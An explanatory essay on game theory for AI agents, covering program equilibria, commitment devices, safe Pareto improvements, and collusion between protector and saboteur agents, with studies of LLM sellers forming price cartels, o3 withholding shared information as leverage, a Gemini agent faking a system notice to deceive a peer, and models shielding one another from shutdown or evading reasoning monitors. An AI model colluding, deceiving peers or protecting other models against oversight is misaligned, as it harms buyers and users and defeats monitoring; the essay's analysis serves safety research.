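If both owners submit a program that cooperates only with a copy of itself, both programs cooperate and each owner gets 3. An owner who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1. The two matching programs are therefore a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. The retaliation happens in the same round as the defection, so the agents don't need to expect to meet again.

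Requiring the two programs to be identical makes cooperation fragile, because a different variable name or an extra space is enough to make two programs defect when they would otherwise cooperate. A program could instead simulate the other and copy what it does, but if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and the process never ends. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a fix in which the program cooperates immediately with a small probability and otherwise runs the simulation. The chain of simulations then eventually reaches a program that cooperates immediately, and every program above it copies that choice.

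Both versions also work only if the owner runs the code it showed. An agent built on a language model is hard to predict from its code, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules. However, such an agent can write a short program to act for it, which another agent can read.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models predict a program's behavior from its code. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

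Imperfect reading can still support cooperation. Suppose a reader correctly identifies cooperators and defectors with probability a, cooperates with the programs it identifies as cooperators, and defects against the rest. A cooperator then gets 3a on average, and a defector gets 5(1 − a) + a. The cooperator does at least as well as the defector if a is at least 5/7, or about 71%, and the best models were well above this. But they were tested on programs from a public library, which nobody had written to fool them. A saboteur would write code that looks cooperative but defects under a condition the reader is likely to miss.

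In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them. They then saw the opponent's program and the results and rewrote their own, ten times in all. Some had instructions to avoid deception, some to deceive when useful, and some only to maximise their payoff. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more, but didn't substantially outscore them.

The programs used the opponent's code most in the first of the ten contests and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and most ended up as variants of tit-for-tat that responded to past moves. The agents largely returned to this older way of making agreements, perhaps because tit-for-tat is common in their training data and works well enough over ten rounds.

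Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to calculate which type of agent would spread if successful types multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can lower each other's scores by taking certain coins, the pure payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture. It's harder to write a simple rule for reciprocity in that game, and most real tasks are more like it than like the prisoner's dilemma.

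*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) independently proposed the similar idea that language models can act as rough interpreters of one another's programs.

### Conditional commitments and conditional disclosure

Agents can also commit to a choice that depends on the other side's commitment, without showing all their code. A promise such as "I will cooperate if you do" isn't enough, because if both sides make it, they can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting. In a 2010 paper, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet avoided this circularity by having each player choose a device from a fixed set. Each device specifies what its owner will do for every device the other player could choose, so every pair of devices has a definite result.

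They proved that such devices can support nearly any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can guarantee itself 1. The devices can therefore support mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 3, but also a deal in which both cooperate half the time and only the second agent cooperates the other half. The first agent then averages 4 and the second 1.5. Both do better than with mutual defection, but each would prefer the first agent's role. The agents can trust each other to keep a deal once they commit to it, but they still have to bargain over which deal to choose.

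Private information can still prevent a deal. In Fearon's bargaining model, B can't tell whether A is strong and offers it only 25 out of 100, so a strong A fights. Proof of strength would help, but A has little reason to provide it without getting something in return, because B can then offer 65, which is no more than a strong A expects from a fight.

Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied devices that disclose information only if certain conditions are met. In this example, A's device could reveal proof of A's strength only if B's device commits to splitting the savings from not fighting. Those savings total 30, so a strong A would get 80 and B would get 20, instead of the 65 and 5 they would get by fighting. B would still offer 25 to an A that showed no proof, so a weak A would lose nothing. B's average payoff would rise from 40 to 47.5.

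A needs proof of its strength that a weak agent couldn't fake. A bank balance is easy to inspect, but it's much harder for A to prove that it could win a fight over a server without revealing its method, which B could then block. B can't forget what it has learned, so the devices must bind B before A discloses anything. If A refuses to disclose, B will conclude that A is probably weak.

An agent can also manipulate another with true information, by choosing what to reveal for its own benefit. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) describes a game in which a cautious player A judges each option by its worst possible result. If B reveals nothing, A moves right and B gets 2. If B truthfully commits to what it would do after a move to the left, A moves left and B gets 3.

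### Replacing a fight with a cheaper one

The devices so far help agents avoid fighting. Agents that can't agree on how to divide something can still agree to make the fight less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to the game that is certain to leave every party at least as well off as otherwise. The parties don't have to estimate how the original game would have gone.

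In one example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each delegates the decision to a commission. Each commission chooses whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to send an army or only the country's leader.

| | Both demand | One demands, the other refrains | Both refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With armies | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| With leaders only | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
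| With leaders only, as the commissions must value it | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If only one country raises an army, it gains 5 and the other loses 5. Left to themselves, both commissions therefore raise armies, and the countries go to war if both demand the desert.

The countries can instead tell their commissions to send only leaders, but to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions now face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, the result is a harmless clash between two leaders. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one, because a country that disarmed alone could be invaded.

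In the symmetric equilibrium of the original game, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 0.75. Both demand it one time in sixteen, and replacing the payoff of −3 with 1 in those cases raises the average to 1. The countries don't need to know these odds as long as they believe that their commissions ignore options that are always worse and play two games with the same structure in the same way.

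Sometimes one side can make such an improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal it, so Robot 2 wastes effort guarding it. Robot 1's owner can forbid theft and set the robot's payoffs so that the two robots still settle their other dispute, over which project to work on, as they would have before. Robot 2 can then stop guarding. But finding such improvements is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for all large games.

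The weak point of the desert agreement is that the commissions have to treat a harmless clash as harmful. If one country secretly lets its commission value the clash at its true payoff of 1, that commission does best to demand the desert every time. The other commission gives way because it still has to avoid a payoff of −3, so the cheating country gets 2 and the honest one gets 0. Each country therefore has to verify what the other's commission really wants, which is harder than checking whether it has an army.

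The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two other forms of the idea. One is simulated conflict, in which agents bargain as usual but, if they fail to agree, simulate the war and accept its result. In Fearon's example where A wins 60% of the time, A would expect 60 instead of 45, and B would expect 40 instead of 25. The tournaments between Mythos 5 agents were a rough version of this, although they measured the speed of programs rather than who would have won the fight. As with a coin toss, the loser has to be bound by the result.

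A surrogate goal protects against threats. Suppose a thief threatens to delete a person's family photographs unless her protector pays. The protector could be designed to care slightly more about a worthless file, and to pay for its safety exactly as it would have paid for the photographs. The thief would then do better to threaten the file, and if bargaining failed, the person would lose nothing she valued. A surrogate goal fails if the thief doubts that the protector really cares about the file, or wants to hurt the person for its own sake. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first published it in 2017.

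An agent that expects fights to do little harm may also demand more, just as insured drivers may take more risks. Its opponent would then be better off refusing the arrangement. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers requiring an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its opponent had not taken part, but it hasn't settled how to define or verify this.

### Two commitments at once

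Committing first is an advantage, but if both sides try it, they can end up committed to incompatible demands. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in their demands before either sees the other's. The demands then add up to 120% of the resource, and neither side can back down.

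Suppose the resource is worth 100, and a fight leaves each side with 35 on average. If only one side commits to demanding 60, the other accepts 40 because that is better than fighting. If neither commits, they split the resource equally.

| | B commits to 60 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A commits to 60 | 35, 35 | 60, 40 |
| A waits | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This has the same structure as the hawk-dove game. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side commits with probability 2/3, so 44% of the time both commit and are locked into a fight. The ability to commit leaves both sides worse off, with an average payoff of 43.3 instead of the 50 they would get if neither could commit.

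A better commitment would include an exception, such as "I demand 60, but if you have locked in an incompatible demand, we split the resource equally." *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) develops this idea as "renegotiation". Each program first calculates the result of the original strategies. If that result is wasteful and both programs allow renegotiation, they replace it with one better for both.

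The exception can also cause problems. If the fallback is always an equal split, a side has less to lose by demanding 60 and will do it more often. The two sides may also insist on different fallbacks, which brings back the original dispute. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the existing proofs assume agents commit independently and can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. It plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering such exceptions, and says that in its experience the models mostly reason poorly about the subject.

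### When help costs nothing

All these devices are meant for agents with a reason to defect. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed that reason and still found that some agents failed to cooperate. In their simulation, ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that need pieces of information held by the others. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece and keeps its own copy. Each agent earns revenue only from the tasks it completes, but is instructed to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole group.

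A simple program that requests everything it needs and answers every request completes about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of this and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50%. Among the eight models, all from 2025, general ability had no significant correlation with performance, but the sample is too small to rule one out.

To find out why agents failed, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the work. When a program made the requests and the agents only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. Its recorded reasoning suggests that it withheld information on purpose. In one private note, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip." About 39% of its private notes mentioned withholding or leverage, compared with none for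 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. It also did badly, at 17%, when requests were automatic and it only had to answer them, and Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that failed to cooperate. But when it made its own requests, it answered about 95% of those it received and completed three times as many tasks. An agent unwilling to share would have done badly in both cases. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed o3-mini or changed how it understood the task.

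o3 was treating a shared task as a negotiation, according to its own notes. Waiting for the other side to give something first can make sense between opponents, but if ten colleagues all wait, nobody gets the information they need. Telling the agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished work raised o3's output by 83%. Giving them a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information they sent nearly tripled it, from 34 tasks to about 100. Even then, o3 completed less than half as many tasks as the simple program.

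## When protector and saboteur cooperate at the person's expense

A truce spares both agents the harm of fighting, but it can hurt a third party whom the fight was protecting. The person with two accounts loses four times as much when the thief pays her protector to leave the large account open as when the two agents fight. Such collusion also threatens the hope that defensive AI will hold off hostile AI, because that hope depends on the two remaining opponents.

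### The price of silence

The standard model of such deals comes from the economist Jean Tirole, who argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (a 1985 working paper, published as an article in 1986) that coalitions can greatly reduce supervision and communication within an organisation. In his model, a principal owns the business, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. The supervisor either finds proof of what the agent did or finds nothing. If it finds proof, the agent can pay it to claim that it found nothing.

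In the example with the accounts, the person is the principal, the protector is the supervisor, and the saboteur is the agent. Suppose one act of sabotage brings the saboteur 10 and costs the person 40, because it destroys records as well as taking money. The protector has proof and can stop the sabotage by reporting it, so the saboteur would pay up to 10 for the protector's silence. But a secret payment loses value because the two have to disguise it or make it in some roundabout form. If it keeps 60% of its value, the protector can receive at most 6. A protector that cares only about its own payoff therefore reports the sabotage only if reporting pays it more than 6.

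The person should offer that much, because a reward of 7 saves her 40 and leaves her 33 better off than if the protector had kept quiet. In general, if the saboteur gains g from the sabotage and a share k of any side payment survives, the reward has to exceed kg. It's worth offering only if she would lose more than the reward to the sabotage. If she would lose only 5, she would do better to let the two agents collude than to pay 7.

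She could also make secret payments harder. If a payment kept only 20% of its value, a reward just above 2 would be enough. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort derive this loss of value instead of assuming it. They find that it depends on how much the colluders stand to gain and how accurate the supervision is, among other things.

The threat of collusion costs the person something even if collusion never happens. If the protector finds proof of only half the attacks, she loses an average of 20 per attack with a protector that nobody could bribe. With one that needs a reward of 7 to refuse bribes, she loses an average of 23.5, because she also pays the reward for the half it proves. That is still much better than losing 40 every time.

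The saboteur might instead pay the protector beforehand to stop watching. An attack earns the saboteur 5 on average if the protector watches and 10 if it doesn't, so the saboteur would pay up to 5, of which the protector would receive 3. Watching earns the protector the reward of 7 half the time, or 3.5 on average, so it refuses the deal if watching uses no resources. But if watching uses computing time worth 1, the reward has to be above 8 for the protector to refuse. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended Tirole's model to such deals and showed that the principal can ignore them if supervision is cheap and likely to find something.

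The saboteur has to approach the protector to strike any deal, and it may give itself away by doing so. *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing* describes a scheme in which the principal rewards the supervisor for passing on what it learns while negotiating a bribe with the agent. The agent expects this, so it refuses to negotiate. The idea suits AI agents because they usually negotiate in text that can be saved. The person could reward her protector for a saved copy of the saboteur's offer, provided she can check that the saboteur wrote it.

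### When rewards create attacks

Tirole's supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. Economists call this hard evidence. If the person had to take the protector's word instead, a reward of 7 per report would give the protector a reason to report an attack every night, whether or not one had happened.

A protector that can make false reports could also threaten to report a harmless agent with a clashing task as a saboteur. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) describes a similar problem with a corrupt police officer. A reward for catching drunk drivers makes the officer less willing to take bribes from them, but the same reward for catching drivers who run red lights may lead the officer to accuse drivers who stopped, or to demand money for not accusing them.

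Khalil and colleagues conclude that a principal should always prevent extortion but may do better to allow some bribery if evidence is easy to forge. A bribe takes money from someone who broke the rules, so it works a little like a fine. Extortion takes money from people who obeyed the rules, which weakens their reason to obey. The argument for tolerating bribes is less convincing when the violation does great harm, as it does here, where the saboteur pays at most 10 for silence and the person loses 40.

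Even good evidence can become unreliable when the protector and saboteur work together. Khalil and colleagues give the example of a blood test after a car accident. The officer can't easily produce a clean sample alone, but can swap the samples if the driver helps. Similarly, a protector might be unable to fake the bank's record of an attempted break-in, but the saboteur can create a real record by attempting a break-in.

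The person's reward would then pay for staged attacks. The saboteur attacks, the protector stops the attack and reports it, and the person pays 7 for the report. The protector keeps 2 and sends 5 to the saboteur, who receives 3. Both gain, although there was never any danger. Six such attacks cost the person 42, more than the sabotage she was trying to prevent would have cost her.

She could avoid this by paying for quiet nights instead of reports, since a staged attack would then earn nothing, but she would have to pay much more often. If the saboteur really attacks one night in ten, unopposed sabotage costs her an average of 4 a night. Rewards of 7 for genuine reports would cost only 0.7 a night, but a bonus of 7 for every quiet night would cost more than the sabotage. She would do better to have someone outside the pair check some of the reports.

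### Collusion without payment

Colluding agents don't always need bribes, which matters because most AI agents have no money of their own. *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (2021) models two agents that work under the same contract. In this model, agents of the same type can collude by sharing the work equally, without any payment, while agents of different types need a payment to collude.

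The saboteur can also offer the protector a future favour instead of money. If keeping quiet today gives the protector a 90% chance of later help worth 7, its silence has an expected value of 6.3. That is more than it could get from the largest bribe, and it leaves no payment for the person to trace. The two agents can enforce the exchange as they would a truce, through repeated dealings or commitments that each can check.

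Shared goals make even favours unnecessary. Suppose the protector counts each unit that the saboteur gains as worth w to itself, and each unit that the person loses as a loss of v. If the saboteur offers nothing, the protector reports when

reward + 40v > 10w.

With w = 0.7 and v = 0, silence is worth 7 to the protector, so a reward of 6.5 is no longer enough. But if v is 0.2, the person's loss counts for 8 and the protector reports without any reward. A little loyalty to the person outweighs a lot of sympathy for the saboteur because the sabotage destroys far more than it brings in. If she lost only 10, her loss would count for 2 and the protector would keep quiet. Sympathy between agents is therefore most likely to matter when each person loses only a little, as when prices are slightly too high.

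Agents with similar training may not need to communicate to cooperate. If each expects the other to reason as it does, both can choose the arrangement that suits them.

### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic tested this with three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, where sellers offer the same product and customers look for the lowest price. Every agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit, so competition should have pushed the retail price down to about 10.

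To see why sellers might resist this, suppose that three of them charge 15 for an item that costs them 10, and together sell 30 items a round. Each earns 50. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 takes all the customers and earns almost 150 that round, but it earns nothing afterwards if the others respond by selling at 10 from then on. Keeping the price at 15 is at least as profitable if the chance of another round is 2/3 or more. For n sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/n, which is 7/8 for eight, so a larger cartel should be harder to sustain.

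When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public price board to match one another's prices to the penny.

Anthropic counts the second result as collusion too, but matched prices alone can't establish that, because sellers in fierce competition also end up with the same price, close to the wholesale price. We would need to know how far above 10 the prices stayed, which Anthropic doesn't report. The agreed price floors are much clearer evidence of collusion. Anthropic doesn't break down the results by the number of sellers either, so we can't tell whether collusion was harder for eight agents than for three.

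Economists already knew that pricing programs could collude without communicating. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple algorithms in a simulated market learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a price cut with a temporary price war. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that had apparently adopted pricing algorithms. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted an algorithm. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that agents built on language models can also set prices above the competitive level on their own.

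Calvano's algorithms typically needed hundreds of thousands of simulated rounds to learn this, while Anthropic's agents needed three at most, presumably because a language model's training data already covers price wars and cartels. A regulator watching for a slow rise in prices might therefore have little time to notice the increase.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how sellers' agents could collude without being told to or messaging each other. Each agent observes that competitors match its price cuts, which lowers everyone's margin, and often follow its price rises, so it concludes that it should stop undercutting. Inspecting the sellers' messages would reveal no collusion, so the paper proposes monitoring the agents' written reasoning. It also proposes that the marketplace require owners to report collusion and withdraw their agents, because the owners profit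 from the collusion too.

Unlike the supervisor in Tirole's problem, which betrays its own principal, the sellers' agents serve theirs well. The harm falls on the buyers, who have no agent acting for them, so making each agent more loyal to its principal would not help them.

The public price board also helps sellers sustain a cartel. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), stable collusion requires colluders to detect cheating and have a credible way to punish it. A board with exact prices reveals every price cut immediately, and rivals can punish the cut by matching it. Showing prices to customers but not to competing agents would make collusion harder, though a seller could probably get around this by posing as a customer.

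Training also affects whether models collude. According to Anderson, Claude models formed cartels in a simulated business contest until Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without the parts of the process it held responsible. Collusion is therefore not inevitable in capable models, but a developer could bring it back by training a model to make money.

### Do models care about one another?

A protector might also be lenient with a saboteur because it treats other AI models as beings whose interests matter. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for signs of this in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another for its own sake.

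The study tested the models in seven settings. In one, an agent is running jobs on a shared computer with just enough capacity to meet its deadline. A second agent arrives and can't start its work unless the first gives up some of its jobs. In others, an agent manages a subordinate that receives abusive comments, reads messages from a peer struggling with a difficult proof, or designs an experiment that might distress another model. On average across the settings, Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard 38% of the time and the other models 27–32%.

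Two of the five models, Claude and Gemini, treated models from their own family better than models from other families. Averaged across settings, the gap between a model's own family and the rest was at most 13 percentage points. Claude favored its own family in five of the seven settings, although the result did not replicate in one of those five. Gemini's gap came mainly from two settings. Grok treated other Grok models worse than models from other families.

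Cassel and colleagues then gave some agents false names. In a setting where agents share resources for procurement, Claude gave resources 51% of the time to GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time to a real Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. The label had a significant effect and the actual model did not. A saboteur might therefore get favourable treatment from a Claude protector just by claiming to be Claude.

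Claude rarely gave the other agent's label as its reason. When it shared resources with an agent labelled Claude, it said it was maximising efficiency in 76% of sessions. When it kept resources from other models, it cited its focus on its own task in 87%. Reading agents' reasoning may therefore fail to catch collusion, because an agent may favour another without writing down why. Summaries of Claude's reasoning did sometimes mention the other agent's identity, so such monitoring would still be of some use.

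In a test with scripted messages, Claude nearly always abandoned its own task to help a peer that expressed high distress, but stayed on task when the peer expressed moderate distress or none. A saboteur could fake such distress. Some agents in the shared-computer setting tried deception when others refused to give up their places. In a message disguised as a system notice, one Gemini agent told a Kimi agent that the simulation was over and that it should cancel its jobs. The agents that received such messages generally recognised the trick.

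None of this shows that the models care about one another. Cassel and colleagues say they measure only apparent regard. A model might comfort a peer because it imitates human manners or avoids anything that resembles harm, and it might share resources because it assumes they have a common goal. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested, although they said so in fewer than 1% of the transcripts.

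An agent's motive matters less to the person who needs protection than what the agent gives up. In the shared-computer setting, an agent that yields its place out of generosity may miss its own user's deadline. This is related to collusion, though milder, and the study didn't test whether regard for another agent leads an agent to hide the other's sabotage. Reassuringly, Cassel and colleagues found no covert sabotage of the research, though the models sometimes refused to design a distressing experiment or added protections nobody had requested, such as a way for the subject to leave. Only Kimi ever refused to design the experiments they considered most valuable for safety, and it did so about 1% of the time.

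Other evidence involves tasks closer to a protector's job. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* reports a study in which models told to assess or switch off another model sometimes protected it, although critics say this may reflect how the researchers set up the experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents cooperated without permission, but Cassel and colleagues consider it unclear whether regard for one another was a factor.

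### Whether diversity keeps agents apart

If similar agents collude easily, one remedy is to use different ones, as Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He held that people can readily avoid collusion among AI systems that answer questions, and can therefore use even superintelligent systems to work on AI safety. His later summary, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, explains that collusion tends to become harder as the participants' abilities, knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse and adversarial. He has in mind auditors, competitors, specialists and teams that look for faults in one another's work.

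Tirole's model shows why extra participants can help. Suppose three protectors each have proof of the sabotage, and the person rewards only the first to report it. The saboteur has to bribe all three to stay silent. If the reward is r, each protector needs a side payment of r/0.6, for a total of 5r. The saboteur has 10 to spend, so any reward above 2 defeats the bribe. With a single protector, the reward would have to be above 6.

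Giving the agents opposed tasks also helps, if their interests are really opposed. If the protector counted everything the saboteur gained as its own loss, the two would be in a zero-sum game. By staying silent, the protector would lose 10 and gain at most 6, so no bribe could work. But telling an agent to oppose another doesn't guarantee that it will value outcomes this way. Anthropic's sellers were competitors, but they soon found a common interest in making customers pay more.

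Both arguments also assume that the protectors make separate decisions, since three protectors that always decide alike are no better than one. Copies of one model often make the same decision. Anthropic's agents all defected in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which left them worse off. Anderson infers from the OpenAI incident that when one copy begins to misbehave in a given situation, others are likely to follow.

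This objection supports Drexler more than it refutes him, because three copies of one model are not diverse. But it does rule out a version of his plan in which a company gives copies of the same model different job titles. Anderson recommends monitoring an agent with a different model, ideally from a different family. The favouritism that Cassel and colleagues found in Claude and Gemini is another reason to do this. Since Claude responded to the label, hiding an agent's name from its monitor might also help, though the agent could still say what it was.

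A more serious objection is that even systems that differ from one another may find a way to cooperate that the people who arranged for them to compete didn't foresee, if the systems are much more capable than those people and would all gain by cooperating. Having different goals doesn't prevent this, since the systems can still share the gains, as a thief and a bribed guard can. Drexler can answer that the designers choose what each system knows, whom it can contact and what it can gain, and that one system refusing the deal may be enough to expose it. Whether this works for superintelligent systems is conjecture, and none of the pricing or welfare experiments tests it.

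I think the case for mixing models is strong for current agents, because they already show shared mistakes and preferences, which can cause harm without a deliberate conspiracy. But using a different model as the monitor won't help for long if developers keep rewarding the behavior it is meant to catch. Anderson warns that when collusion brings a high reward in training, adding another model to penalize it gives agents a reason to collude more subtly or to get the monitor to collude with them.
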